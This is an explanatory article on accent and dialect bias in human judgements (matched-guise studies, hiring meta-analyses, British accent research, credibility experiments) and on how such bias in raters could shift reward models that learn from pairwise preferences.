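# Accent Bias and the Rating of AI Outputs in Non-Standard Registers

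## What are accent, register and the privileged variety, and how is bias measured?

Accent bias is the habit of judging what people say partly by how they pronounce it. In *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*, Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026) had 192 Calgary residents listen to men answering the question "What makes you a good candidate for this job?" All the men read from the same four scripts of about 120 words, one for each of four jobs, including bus driver and school principal. Half of the men had grown up speaking English and half Spanish. Listeners rated how likely they would be to hire each candidate on a scale from 1 to 100, and they rated the Spanish speakers about 7 points lower.

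Researchers have run experiments like this since around 1960. The results now matter for artificial intelligence because companies train AI systems on human judgements. People read machine-written answers and mark the better ones, and those marks shape what the system writes later. Written text has no accent, but people may judge it by its grammar, vocabulary and tone much as they judge a speaker by voice. To find out whether they do, researchers have to separate several things that people usually group together as "accent".

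### Accent, dialect and register

Linguists use *accent* for pronunciation alone. A *dialect* has its own grammar and vocabulary, and usually its own pronunciation too. *Variety* covers both. Markl and Lai point out in *Everyone has an accent* that, by these definitions, every speaker has an accent and the *standard variety* is itself a dialect. It differs from other dialects in that schools, employers and official bodies treat it as correct. Its grammar is no more regular or complex than theirs.

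*Register* is the style of language that suits a situation. One person, in one dialect, writes differently to a court and to a friend.

A single sentence can show the differences. The sound patterns for the two accents in the table come from *Accent Bias in Britain* (Levon, Sharma and colleagues, 2020). Received Pronunciation (RP) is the accent of the British upper and upper-middle classes. Multicultural London English began among young working-class East Londoners of different ethnicities, and it has its own grammar and vocabulary as well as sounds.

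| What changes | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard variety, neutral register) | The firm hasn't done anything about the order. |
| Accent: Received Pronunciation | The firm hasn't done anything about the awdah. |
| Accent: Multicultural London English | De firm hasn't done anyfing about de order. |
| Dialect | The firm ain't done nothing about the order. |
| Register: legal | The firm has taken no action in respect of the said order. |
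| Register: casual | Firm's done zilch about that order. |

The dialect sentence would be grammatical in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety spoken mainly by Black Americans, and in many working-class dialects of Britain. Its double negative follows the rule that "anything" becomes "nothing" when the verb is negative. Someone who knows only the standard rule hears a mistake. The accent sentences look strange because English spelling doesn't normally show pronunciation. A Londoner who says "anyfing" still writes "anything".

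Many people speak the standard variety in a local accent, with standard grammar but local vowels. Levon and colleagues recorded interview answers in a formal register and standard grammar, changing only the accent. Much accent research therefore holds grammar and register constant and varies only accent, which written answers don't have.

In *Hear, hear! A review of accent discrimination at work*, Hideg, Shen and Koval (2024) divide non-standard accents into regional accents and non-native accents, which carry over sounds from a first language. They report that non-native accents generally have a stronger effect on how others treat the speaker.

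Evaluators usually see formal standard English as the absence of a style. A register that they treat this way, as the neutral sign of quality, is a *privileged register*. The same assumption appears in research instruments. Markl and Lai found 15 speech-technology papers that asked listeners to rate how accented someone sounded, and most used a scale that began at "no accent". The top of the Calgary scale was also "not accented at all", but its native English speakers averaged 77 out of 100, so listeners evidently heard some accent in them too.

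### Core and peripheral varieties

People also rank varieties of English by country. In 1985 the linguist Braj Kachru sorted the world's Englishes into three circles. The inner circle includes countries such as Britain, the United States and Australia, where most people speak English from birth. In the outer circle, which includes India, Nigeria and Singapore, English arrived with colonial rule and remained in government and schools. The expanding circle includes countries such as Germany and China, where people learn English as a foreign language. Kachru argued that the inner circle provides norms, the outer circle develops its own, and the expanding circle depends on norms from elsewhere. Varieties that provide the norms are *core* varieties, and those that people judge by norms from elsewhere are *peripheral*.

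The number or skill of a variety's speakers does not by itself determine whether it is privileged. Nejjari, Gerritsen and colleagues (2020), in *Where does a 'foreign' accent matter?*, note that English is an official language in Singapore, that it has developed its own pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar there, and that a growing number of Singaporeans call it their first language. Even so, learners abroad do not take Singaporean English as their model.

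Other languages have the same structure. Linguists call a language *pluricentric* when it has several centres, each with its own standard. German has separate standards in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The centres rarely have equal status. Michael Clyne, who did much to develop the idea in the early 1990s, observed that speakers in the dominant country tend to regard their own standard as the language itself and the others as charming deviations. For example, *Jänner* is correct Austrian German for January, but an editor in Hamburg may change it to *Januar*.

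Peripheral varieties do not score lower everywhere, because ratings also depend on who is listening. Nejjari and colleagues played Dutch-accented, standard British and standard American English to 1,699 listeners in Germany, Spain and Singapore. The German listeners rated the Dutch accent as highly as the other two, and the Spanish and Singaporean listeners rated it higher. All three groups understood it equally well. Dutch speakers of English are unusually proficient, so the result may not extend to less prestigious accents.

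In persuasion research, "peripheral" describes a way of thinking, not a variety of language. In the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people who weigh the arguments in a message follow the "central route", and people who go by surface cues, such as the speaker's looks or the number of arguments, follow the "peripheral route". A reader could process either a core or a peripheral variety by either route.

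### The matched-guise test

Accents are hard to compare fairly because speakers also differ in voice, speed, confidence and what they choose to say. The Montreal psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues addressed this problem with the *matched-guise test* in a study published in 1960. Four bilingual men each read the same philosophical passage once in French and once in English. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* recounts that two other men supplied one filler recording each, so listeners heard ten recordings and were meant to believe that ten different men had made them. The listeners rated every voice for traits such as intelligence, dependability and kindness, and the researchers compared each bilingual man's French ratings with his English ones. Because the man and the message were the same, any difference had to come from the language.

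The 130 young Montrealers who took part, including the French speakers, favoured English. *Thirty Years After Bill 101* (Kircher, 2014) connects this with the city of the time, where an English-speaking minority held a disproportionate share of the well-paid jobs. Researchers usually split the ratings into *status* (how useful or prestigious a language is) and *solidarity* (how much attachment it inspires). Kircher reports that when the test was repeated in 1984, seven years after a law had made French the main language of work in Quebec, French-speaking listeners still gave English more status but had come to rate the two languages equally on solidarity. In a 2004 repeat, they again preferred English on both. The test seems to measure how listeners regard a group, which changes over time.

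Some researchers still use single-speaker designs. In ASU News' *Why the voice behind the message changes how we perceive it* (2026), Reihane Boghrati of Arizona State University describes experiments in which one speaker gave the same talk in Persian and American accents, and listeners found the speaker less warm and friendly with the Persian accent.

Few people can produce two accents convincingly, though, and a performer may overdo one of them. Many researchers therefore use a looser form, the *verbal guise*, in which different speakers read the same text in their natural accents. Nguyen and Wellman (2024), in *Prototypically American*, recorded four men, one with a standard American accent and the others with Eastern European, West African and East Asian accents, and kept the script, CV and job advertisement identical. A pilot with 110 people found the clips about equally clear, but listeners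 rated the standard speaker easier to understand, at 5.6 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale. With only one speaker per accent, the study cannot show how much of this difference, or of a listener's dislike for a recording, is due to the accent rather than the man's voice.

The Calgary experiment also used a verbal guise, with four voices on each side. That is better than one, but the estimate still depends heavily on which eight men were recorded. The gap of 7.3 points has a standard error, or typical margin of uncertainty, of 2.5.

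Written guises, which present the same content on paper in two varieties, bring the matched-guise method closer to machine text. Soukup searched a database for matched-guise studies from 2000 to 2010 and found 36, of which six used written guises. Writing removes the problem of voices, but whoever turns a formal answer into dialect or slang may also make it shorter, vaguer or livelier, so someone has to check that the content stayed the same.

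The other variation doesn't hide that both recordings are of the same speaker. Soukup once piloted a test in Oman on the nephew of a bilingual speaker. He recognised his aunt in both recordings and still rated her much less educated, though slightly more likeable, when she spoke the minority language Baluchi instead of Arabic. A single listener is weak evidence, but if the effect holds more widely, it matters for AI, because people who compare two machine-written answers usually know that a machine wrote both.

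### Two measures of bias

The simplest measure is the gap in rating at equal quality: take one answer in two varieties and subtract. Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the gap by the spread of the scores, which gives *Cohen's d*:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is how far individual scores typically lie from their average. Teló and colleagues also asked how easy each man was to understand. The native English speakers averaged 85.1 with a standard deviation of 19.5, and the Spanish speakers averaged 63.4 with a standard deviation of 25.3. Combining the two deviations gives √((19.5² + 25.3²) / 2), or about 22.6. Dividing the 21.7-point gap between the averages by 22.6 gives a d of 0.96, which is large by the usual rule of thumb (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random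 rating of a native English speaker would be higher than a random rating of a Spanish speaker about three times in four.

The hiring gap was much smaller. If the hiring scores had varied as much as these, the 7.3-point gap would equal a d of about 0.3, and the native speaker would score higher about 59 times in 100.

A gap in ratings could mean that the listeners under-rated the Spanish speakers, over-rated the English speakers, or did some of both. Telling these apart requires an independent score for the content. Sharma, Levon and colleagues, in *Methods for the study of accent bias and access to elite professions*, obtained one by having 40 lawyers rate written versions of mock interview answers. This is harder with AI outputs, because the written text is already in some register. Tasks with a checkable answer come closest to a neutral measure.

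Sharma and colleagues wanted those paper ratings for a second measure: whether listeners can still tell good answers from poor ones. For each of ten interview questions they prepared a better and a worse answer, and had speakers record them in different accents. An average preference for accent A is compatible with quite different outcomes for the people being judged, as some invented scores out of 10 illustrate:

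| Pattern | Good answer, accent A | Good answer, accent B | Poor answer, accent A | Poor answer, accent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gap at every quality | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Accent outweighs quality | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Gap for good answers only | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Accent A is rated one point higher on average in every row. If the gap is the same for good and poor answers, and quality affects the rating more than accent does, a recruiter still ranks both good answers above both poor ones. If accent affects the rating more than quality does, a poor answer in accent A beats a good answer in accent B, and the recruiter hires the wrong person. If the gap appears only in good answers, speakers of accent B get less credit for answering well.

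Something like the last pattern has also appeared outside the laboratory. Sharma and colleagues cite an American experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs under White-sounding and Black-sounding names. A stronger CV brought significantly more callbacks under a White-sounding name, but not under a Black-sounding one.

The two measures can also give different results. *Accent bias and perceptions of professional competence in England* (Levon, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reports that a public sample of 848 people in the British project showed bias against certain accents. Accent Bias in Britain's *Results* page reports that 61 lawyers and recruiters in the project distinguished good answers from poor ones regardless of accent.

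### From a rater to a reward model

A *rater* is a person who scores or compares AI outputs. Some raters give each output a score, such as 1 to 7 for helpfulness. Others see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers often prefer comparisons for training because one rater's 5 may be another's 6, and picking the better answer doesn't require a shared scale.

No company can have people judge every sentence that a model writes in training. Developers therefore use the raters' choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that reads an answer and gives it a number. The usual method turns the difference between two numbers into a predicted choice:

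probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The reward model predicts an even split between raters when two answers have equal scores, and predicts that raters will choose answer A 73% of the time when A scores 1 point higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The developers then train the AI system to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

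The record shows which answer a rater picked, but usually not why. Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers with equally good content, one in formal standard English and the other in dialect, and choose the formal one 59 times in 100, the rate that a d of 0.3 would suggest. The scores that best fit those choices put the formal answer ahead by ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. If the formal answer's content is then made slightly worse, by 0.2 on the same scale, it still leads by 0.16, and the reward model predicts that raters will prefer it 54% of the time. So a modest preference for formal English at equal quality is enough to put the worse answer first, at least when the two are close in content, and further training can enlarge that preference.

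Developers also use an *AI judge*, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. The written matched-guise test works on reward models and AI judges as it does on people. Researchers give them the same answer in two varieties and compare the scores.

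## How much lower are accented speakers rated when the content is the same?

In the average hiring experiment, a candidate with a standard accent outscores an equally good candidate with a non-standard one about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no bias. This figure comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Individual studies vary a good deal, and a British team found no significant gap among 61 lawyers and recruiters.

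### The average gap

*A meta-analysis of the effects of speakers' accents on interpersonal evaluations* (Fuertes, Gottdiener and colleagues, 2012) pooled 116 results from 20 studies that compared standard accents with foreign and minority ones. Listeners favoured the standard accents, especially when the standard was American Network English, the accent of national broadcasters.

Those studies covered all kinds of impressions, while later meta-analyses look only at job candidates. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) draws on 27 studies from six countries. *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar question with more participants. *Do ethnic, migration-based, and regional language varieties put applicants at a disadvantage?* (Schulte, Basch and colleagues, 2024) also includes regional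 dialects, so some of the candidates may have differed in more than pronunciation.

| Meta-analysis | What the researchers pooled | Gap in ratings of job candidates (d) | How often the standard speaker scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 139 effects, 4,576 participants | 0.47 | 63 in 100 |
| Maindidze and colleagues | 41 separate effects, 7,596 participants | 0.46 | 63 in 100 |
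| Schulte and colleagues | 109 effects, 3,615 raters | 0.51 | 64 in 100 |

All three teams were looking for the same kind of study, so their samples must overlap, which makes their close agreement weaker confirmation than it would be if the samples were independent. The agreement does suggest that the figure doesn't depend much on how the reviewers chose and weighted the studies. Schulte and colleagues also checked for publication bias, which arises when striking results get published and dull ones don't, and found that it had only a limited effect.

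The last column of the table is calculated from the one before it. Dividing a d of 0.47 by √2, because both candidates' ratings vary, gives 0.33. In a normal distribution, 63% of values lie below the point 0.33 standard deviations above the mean.

A gap of this size puts candidates with non-standard accents at a greater disadvantage when there are fewer places. Suppose an employer sets the score for a callback so that 10% of candidates with standard accents reach it. If both groups' scores are equally spread out, about 4% of equally good candidates with non-standard accents will reach it.

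### Which speakers lose most

Meta-analysts also look for *moderators*, conditions that make a gap wider or narrower. Spence's and Maindidze's teams both found a wider gap for women, and Maindidze's found it wider still when most of the raters were women. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Spence wrote that men in the pooled studies did equally well whatever their accent. ANU's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women* describes a similar result from Australia, where 153 listeners rated 30 voices for employability. Women with Anglo accents were rated highest, ahead of Anglo men, and women with non-Anglo accents were rated lowest.

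Accented men aren't always rated the same as other men, though. All eight speakers in the Calgary experiment were men, and listeners rated the Spanish speakers about 7 points lower.

The reviewers disagree about whether the kind of accent matters. Spence and colleagues found a strong bias against foreign accents and none against regional ones. However, the University of Queensland's *UQ research reveals accent discrimination in hiring* (2022) gives American versus British English as its example of a regional difference. Both are standard varieties in their own countries, so comparing them reveals little about how an English employer judges a Cockney accent. Maindidze and colleagues found no significant difference between types of accent, and Schulte and colleagues found only limited support for one.

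They also disagree about whether the type of job matters. In Spence's data the bias was stronger for jobs that involve a lot of communication, while in Maindidze's the amount of speaking a job required made no significant difference. Neither team found that the gap depended on how easy the candidates were to understand. None of these null results is very firm, because comparing a few dozen studies that differ in many ways at once can easily miss a real difference.

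### Accent names and recorded voices

The Accent Bias in Britain project measured attitudes to accents with and without audio. In the part without audio, Levon and colleagues asked 827 people to rate 38 accents by name, from 1 to 7, for prestige and for pleasantness. "Queen's English", Edinburgh English and the respondent's own accent all ranked in the top ten for prestige. Birmingham ranked last, and Indian, Afro-Caribbean, Liverpool and Cockney accents were also in the bottom ten.

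The psychologist Howard Giles had run a similar survey around 1970, and a team working with the BBC repeated it in 2004 with more than 5,000 people. Sharma, Levon and Ye compared all three surveys in *50 years of British accent bias* and found that the ranking had hardly changed, although the lowest-rated accents had gained a little. The researchers also noted in The Conversation that French-accented English has high prestige, so British people don't mark down every foreign accent.

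Ratings of accent names only roughly indicate how people treat speakers. Someone can report that Birmingham English has little prestige in Britain without thinking less of anybody who speaks it. The team therefore played another 1,062 people recordings of ten candidates for a trainee post at a law firm, each giving a 20-second answer. The candidates were young men, two for each of five accents. The accents were Received Pronunciation (RP); Multicultural London English; Estuary English, which people associate with white working-class and lower-middle-class Londoners; General Northern English, which is middle-class; and the working-class English of West Yorkshire.

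Cardoso, Levon and colleagues, in *Inter-speaker variation and the evaluation of British English accents in employment contexts*, give the average ratings out of 10 from 1,014 of these listeners:

| Rating | RP | General Northern | West Yorkshire | Estuary | Multicultural London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.69 | 6.64 | 6.66 | 6.53 | 6.55 |
| Expertise | 6.56 | 6.47 | 6.51 | 6.36 | 6.42 |
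| Hireability | 6.82 | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.62 | 6.62 |
| Likeability | 6.51 | 6.56 | 6.57 | 6.43 | 6.44 |

RP leads on everything except likeability, and the two working-class London accents trail. The differences are statistically significant but tiny. On hireability, RP is 0.2 points ahead of both London accents and the standard deviation is about 2, so d is about 0.1. An RP speaker would outscore a Londoner about 53 times in 100. This effect is roughly a fifth of the size found in the meta-analyses, perhaps because all the speakers were men and native speakers of English. Class alone doesn't explain the order, since the working-class West Yorkshire speakers did about as well as the middle-class speakers.

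The average effect is small, but it also varies between listeners. In a separate analysis of 846 listeners in England, Levon, Sharma and colleagues found no significant effect of accent by itself, only effects among particular groups. Older listeners in the South marked down both London accents, and older listeners in the Midlands marked down Multicultural London English. The project's publications put the dividing age at 40 or 45. Younger listeners rated all five accents about equally. Earlier surveys had found the same difference between young and old, so the team suspects that people's attitudes become more conventional as they age, and doubts that the bias is dying out.

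Five of the ten questions tested legal knowledge, and listeners rated every speaker's answers to those questions higher than their answers to the rest. Even on those answers, older southern listeners rated the London accents lower than the others.

Ratings also depended heavily on how much listeners cared about seeming prejudiced. After the recordings, participants filled in a questionnaire on their "motivation to control a prejudiced response", which measures the wish not to appear prejudiced rather than the absence of prejudice. People with high scores rated all the speakers more favourably. Accent Bias in Britain reports that among older listeners in the South and Midlands, only those with low scores marked down the London accents. We can't tell from the ratings whether the others heard the answers without bias or noticed a bias and corrected for it. If they corrected for it, the gap could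 return when they are tired, hurried or unaware that accent is at issue.

Ratings also differed between speakers of the same accent. The project had two speakers of Multicultural London English, whom Cardoso and colleagues call Mark and Eric. Listeners often placed Mark among the best of all ten candidates and consistently placed Eric among the worst. Both men read the same texts, but Eric said "d" for "th" in words like "there" 56% of the time and Mark 2% of the time. Eric also pronounced the "k" in words like "contract" further back in the mouth, which Mark never did. In a pilot with 50 people, listeners thought Eric was less educated and more often took him to be Black. The average of 6.55 for Multicultural London English clearly describes neither man, though two speakers are too few to prove that the strength of the accent made the difference.

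### The lawyers

Accent Bias in Britain's *Attitudes at work* tested whether listeners could still tell good answers from poor ones. The listeners were 61 lawyers and graduate recruiters, most of them from six large corporate law firms, who had worked in the law for an average of 13.7 years. Ten speakers each recorded a good and a poor answer to ten questions, which made 200 recordings. Each listener heard ten of them, two in each accent, and never heard the same speaker or question twice. The poor answers were only slightly worse, so that listeners couldn't guess the purpose of the study and raise their scores for some accents to hide a bias.

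The lawyers rated the good answers higher in every accent, and their judgements of expertise showed no significant preference for RP or against the working-class accents. Their scores closely matched those of other lawyers who had only read the answers. Levon and colleagues conclude that people in powerful positions can disregard accent. They describe a bias that is strongest when people rate accents by name, weaker when they rate voices, and weakest when they make professional judgements.

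Among the good answers, those in Estuary English and Multicultural London English received by far the lowest individual scores. Most lawyers did not rate them this way, and the researchers suggest that there may be "pockets" of strong bias. An average can look fair even when a few people give speakers of one accent too little credit for good answers, and a candidate who meets only one or two interviewers could be marked down by one of those few.

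The meta-analysis by Schulte and colleagues seems to contradict the lawyers' result. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024) reports no evidence that human resources professionals were less biased than other people. Raters who spoke a non-standard variety themselves were no more lenient.

A study from Turkey supports the point about raters' own speech. In *To hire or not to hire*, Kuyucu, Erden and colleagues (2026) asked 391 Turkish-speaking students to assess candidates for tutoring jobs. The students rated candidates with an American accent as more competent than those with a Turkish accent like their own. They preferred the American-accented candidates for English tutoring, where that may be a reasonable choice, but also for maths tutoring.

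Sample size explains part of the conflict over professionals. Each lawyer heard each accent twice, which gives 122 ratings per accent. If those ratings varied about as much as the public's, the difference between two accents had a standard error of roughly 2 × √(2/122), or 0.26 points. The public's gap in hireability was only 0.2 points, so the study would probably have missed a gap of that size among the lawyers. It would very likely have detected a gap as large as the one in the meta-analyses, which would be about 0.9 points on this scale. The result is therefore good evidence that these lawyers were less biased than the average listener in a hiring experiment, but hardly any evidence that they were less biased than the British public.

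The finding of "no evidence" that professionals differ is weak too, because it comes from comparing 22 studies that also differed in their accents, languages and questions.

Levon and colleagues credit professionalism and diversity training in top law firms for this result. They may be right, but the study had no comparison group of untrained lawyers. Practice alone doesn't seem to be the reason, since years worked in the law made no discernible difference. The setting could matter more, because the lawyers knew that researchers were studying their ratings, and many took part through their employers. The researchers acknowledge in The Conversation that they tested whether lawyers *can* ignore accent and don't know how many make the effort at work. One lawyer admitted to them that almost every week an accent affects the first impression of someone new, and that a posh voice suggests education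 and reliability.

The task may also have reduced the effect of accent. In most accent experiments, every candidate gives an equally good answer, so a listener looking for differences finds little except the voice. The lawyers heard answers that differed in quality and had the expertise to notice. If this explanation is correct, accent should matter most when answers are hard to tell apart or when the listener doesn't know enough to judge them.

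### Competence and warmth

The size of the gap also depends on which traits researchers ask about. Fuertes and colleagues looked at three groups of traits: status, solidarity, and dynamism (liveliness). Later researchers often speak of competence and warmth, which are close to status and solidarity.

Schulte and colleagues found a gap of 0.70 standard deviations for competence and only 0.17 for warmth. A speaker with a standard accent would be rated higher than an accented speaker 69 times in 100 on competence and 55 times in 100 on warmth. Researchers who ask only whether people like an accent will therefore miss most of the penalty. Raters of AI outputs mainly judge whether an answer is correct or helpful, which is closer to judging competence than warmth.

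Perceived competence also seems to matter more than warmth in the decision to hire. Maindidze and colleagues found that the gap was widest where interviewers thought people with non-standard accents were less competent, and that beliefs about warmth predicted the gap less well. The direction of causation isn't certain, because someone who has already decided against a candidate may lower their competence rating to match.

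A prestigious accent can even make a speaker seem less likeable. The British public found the northern speakers the most likeable. The lawyers rated RP speakers slightly lower than the rest for likeability, and Accent Bias in Britain suggests that they may associate the accent with high status and little fellow feeling, or expect better answers from people who sound educated. The wish not to seem prejudiced raised lawyers' ratings of the speakers' likeability but had no significant effect on their ratings of competence.

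In doctoral research described by McGill University, Mori found in two studies that how attractive or friendly a voice sounded predicted perceived competence better than accent did. Any accent penalty may therefore be smaller than the effect of a pleasant voice.

### Audiences and pay

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence is self-reported. Levon and colleagues cite a 2006 survey by a British professional body for human resources in which 76% of employers admitted discriminating by accent. The Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, found that 29% of senior managers from working-class families said they had been mocked for their accent at work. Figures like these show that accent causes problems in working life, but they don't measure how much it affects who gets hired.

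In *Public Speakers With Nonnative Accents Garner Less Engagement*, Zewail, Sepehri and colleagues (2025) used software to analyse 5,367 online TED talks and found that speakers with non-native accents got fewer views and likes. Boghrati, one of the researchers, told ASU News that this held after accounting for the speaker's fame, race and gender, the topic, the talk's emotional tone and other qualities of the voice.

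No two TED talks have the same content, so the comparison depends on how well those adjustments account for the differences. People also choose a talk before they hear it, so an accent could reduce views only indirectly, for instance if fewer viewers finished the talk and shared it.

The team therefore also tested a single speaker in a Persian and an American accent, first on 462 American adults and then on 916. ESSEC Knowledge's *Does your accent shape your impact?* reports that listeners rated the speaker as less trustworthy, less competent and colder with the Persian accent. They also found the talk harder to follow and were less inclined to engage with it. The larger sample showed the same effect, but both samples heard the same speaker. The Persian accent lowered ratings of warmth as well as status, whereas the northern English accents had raised ratings of warmth.

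In *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs*, Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues (2025) had 522 people in the United States take a maths test and a verbal test, each with 15 questions, and record a few sentences about coffee, ice cream and colours. They chose 72 of these people as "workers", half of them with a foreign accent. Another 1,472 people acted as employers. For each worker, an employer saw a short profile with age, gender, ethnicity and education, listened to the recording and guessed the worker's score on one of the tests. To encourage accuracy, closer guesses gave employers a better chance of a bonus.

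The researchers also controlled for differences between speakers' voices. They used AI software to convert every recording to one of two artificial voices, one male and one female, while keeping the worker's pronunciation and intonation. About half of the employers heard these versions. The rest heard the same words in the same artificial voices with a neutral American accent. Any extra gap in the first group must come from the accent.

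Hearing the accent lowered employers' guesses of accented workers' scores, relative to their guesses for other workers, by 0.33 points in maths (4.6% of the average score) and 0.66 points in the verbal test (6.7%). The maths result is striking because the test needed hardly any English, and the employers knew that.

It is harder to establish whether the guesses were unfair. The accented workers did score lower, by about 0.9 points in maths and 0.8 in the verbal test, though with only 72 workers the maths difference could easily be chance. Taveras and colleagues conclude that the employers' beliefs did not accurately reflect real differences. One of their tests adds each worker's true score to the calculation and checks whether the gap shrinks. But employers in both groups judged the same 72 workers, so the true scores were about equal between the groups, and adding them should hardly change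 the gap whether or not the guesses were fair.

Some employers had to state the most they would pay for a worker's test result, knowing only the worker's profile and recording. Hearing the accent lowered their offers to accented workers by 3.0 cents (3.5%) in maths and 7.2 cents (7.9%) in the verbal test. Other employers also learned how the worker had done on five of the 15 questions. Among them, the difference in offers disappeared in maths but was 10.2 cents (16%) in the verbal test. Knowing part of the score gave these employers less reason to rely on accent, although relying on it a little could still be reasonable because five questions don't determine the full score. In the verbal test, they relied on accent at least as much as the employers who knew none of the score.

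## Why do listeners mark accented speech down?

Psychologists have three main explanations for accent bias. The first is that accented speech takes more effort to understand, and listeners mistake their own difficulty for a fault in the message or the speaker. The second is that listeners infer a speaker's group from the accent and apply their stereotypes about that group. The third is that listeners who believe a speaker is foreign expect an accent, and so hear a stronger one than the recording contains.

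All three could be true at once, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should lower a rating | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Anything that makes speech harder to follow | Add noise to a native speaker's recording |
| Stereotype | Low standing of the speaker's group | Compare accents that are equally easy to understand |
| Expectation | A belief that the speaker is foreign, even if it is false | Play one recording with different faces |

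### Does harder speech sound less true?

Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easy a message feels to take in. *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (Lev-Ari and Keysar, 2010) describes earlier experiments in which this ease affected belief. People were more likely to believe "Osorno is in Chile" when the print colour made it easier to read. They also thought "woes unite foes" more accurate than "woes unite enemies", apparently because it rhymes. People may have learned from experience to treat ease as a rough sign of truth, because people repeat true statements more often than false ones and repetition makes a statement easier to take in. When researchers exposed people to the opposite pattern, the effect reversed.

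Lev-Ari and Keysar wanted to know whether a foreign accent makes people doubt a statement the way hard-to-read print does. Listeners might also doubt foreign speakers because they think foreigners know less, so the researchers presented the speakers as only passing on someone else's statements. Each of the 30 American listeners first recorded five trivia statements that the experimenter had written, supposedly for later participants to hear. They learned which statements were true only after recording them, which showed them that a speaker's background had nothing to do with whether a statement was correct.

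They then heard 45 statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can". Native speakers read 15 of them, speakers with a mild accent 15, and speakers with a heavy accent 15. Each group had three speakers, and all nine had recorded every statement, so the researchers could rotate the statements between voices. Listeners marked each statement on a 14 cm line from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

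The average mark was at 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for mild accents and 6.84 cm for heavy ones. The gap of about 0.7 cm is 5% of the line's length. Accent seemed to matter just as much when listeners said they already knew the answer, but those statements were only 6% of the total, too few to show much.

One result doesn't fit the effort explanation well. Heavy accents are harder to understand than mild ones, yet listeners believed speakers with either about equally. Lev-Ari and Keysar suggest that listeners may have noticed the heavy accents and partly corrected for them. In a second experiment, they told listeners about the effect in advance. Listeners then believed speakers with mild accents as much as native speakers, but still believed those with heavy accents less.

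The messenger set-up also removes only one kind of prejudice. It gives listeners no reason to think the speaker ignorant, but they may still dislike foreign speech. Lev-Ari and Keysar point out that the listeners couldn't identify the speakers' first languages afterwards, though someone can dislike a foreign accent without knowing where it comes from.

### The replications

Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, tried to extend the result. If effort is the cause, noise over a native speaker's voice should also make statements less believable. They played trivia statements by one native speaker to 26 students at three levels of white noise, and to two smaller groups with background voices. Separate listeners confirmed that louder noise generally made the statements harder to understand, but the truth ratings hardly changed.

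The researchers then tested accents and found no difference in how much 65 students believed 48 statements heard in native, Brazilian Portuguese and Korean accents. In a last experiment, 60 students read a product's specifications, heard a review and estimated the price. They gave much higher estimates after favourable reviews than after unfavourable ones, so they were clearly listening. But accented reviews affected their estimates as much as native ones did, even though other listeners had rated the accented speech much harder to understand (3.5 against 1.1 on a seven-point scale).

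Souza and Markman's truth experiment had twice as many listeners as the original and about as many statements per accent, so it would probably have detected an effect of the original size. But they checked only how foreign its speakers sounded, not how hard they were to understand, and a strong but clear accent may take little effort to follow. The price experiment doesn't have this problem, although estimating a price is different from judging whether a statement is true.

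A Czech study at first seemed to reproduce the effect. In *Credibility of Native and Non-Native Speakers of English Revisited*, Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl (2017) played a slightly simplified set of the original statements to 121 students in Prague and Łódź who spoke English as a foreign language. The students believed six native speakers more than six non-native ones, but the pattern was less clear when the researchers separated the speakers by origin. The students believed the British speakers most, but they did not believe the Americans significantly more than the Czechs. They also believed the Czech speakers no more than speakers with French, Arabic and Russian accents, although two-thirds of the listeners were Czech and presumably found a Czech accent easier to follow.

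*Is there an interlanguage speech credibility benefit?* (2016) describes another Czech experiment, with native and foreign-accented speech in noise. *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility* (Truong and Weber, 2024) reports that native listeners showed no bias in their ratings. The time listeners took to respond correlated mildly with how far they believed a statement, which gives limited support to the effort explanation.

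Two Swiss studies found no effect of accent on whether listeners believed a statement. In one, 377 people judged statements in French or German, spoken in native and foreign accents. Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl recount that these listeners held stereotypes about which language groups were credible, and mostly favoured their own, but accent made no difference to what they believed. In the other, Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax (2021) tested familiar and unfamiliar accents in French, and native listeners did not find foreign-accented statements less true.

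Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, changed the design so that each of their 60 Italian listeners heard only native or only foreign voices, because hearing both may itself make people think about groups. The 20 foreign speakers came from 16 countries, so listeners had little chance to get used to any one accent.

The experiment used the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to believe a statement more if they have heard it before. Listeners heard 40 statements and said whether each was interesting. After five minutes of arithmetic, they rated the truth of those statements and 40 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. Repetition raised ratings by 0.59 points for native voices and 0.65 for foreign ones. The researchers had expected it to raise ratings less when the speech was hard to follow, because repetition probably works by making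 a statement easier to take in. New statements averaged 3.58 in native voices and 3.50 in foreign ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

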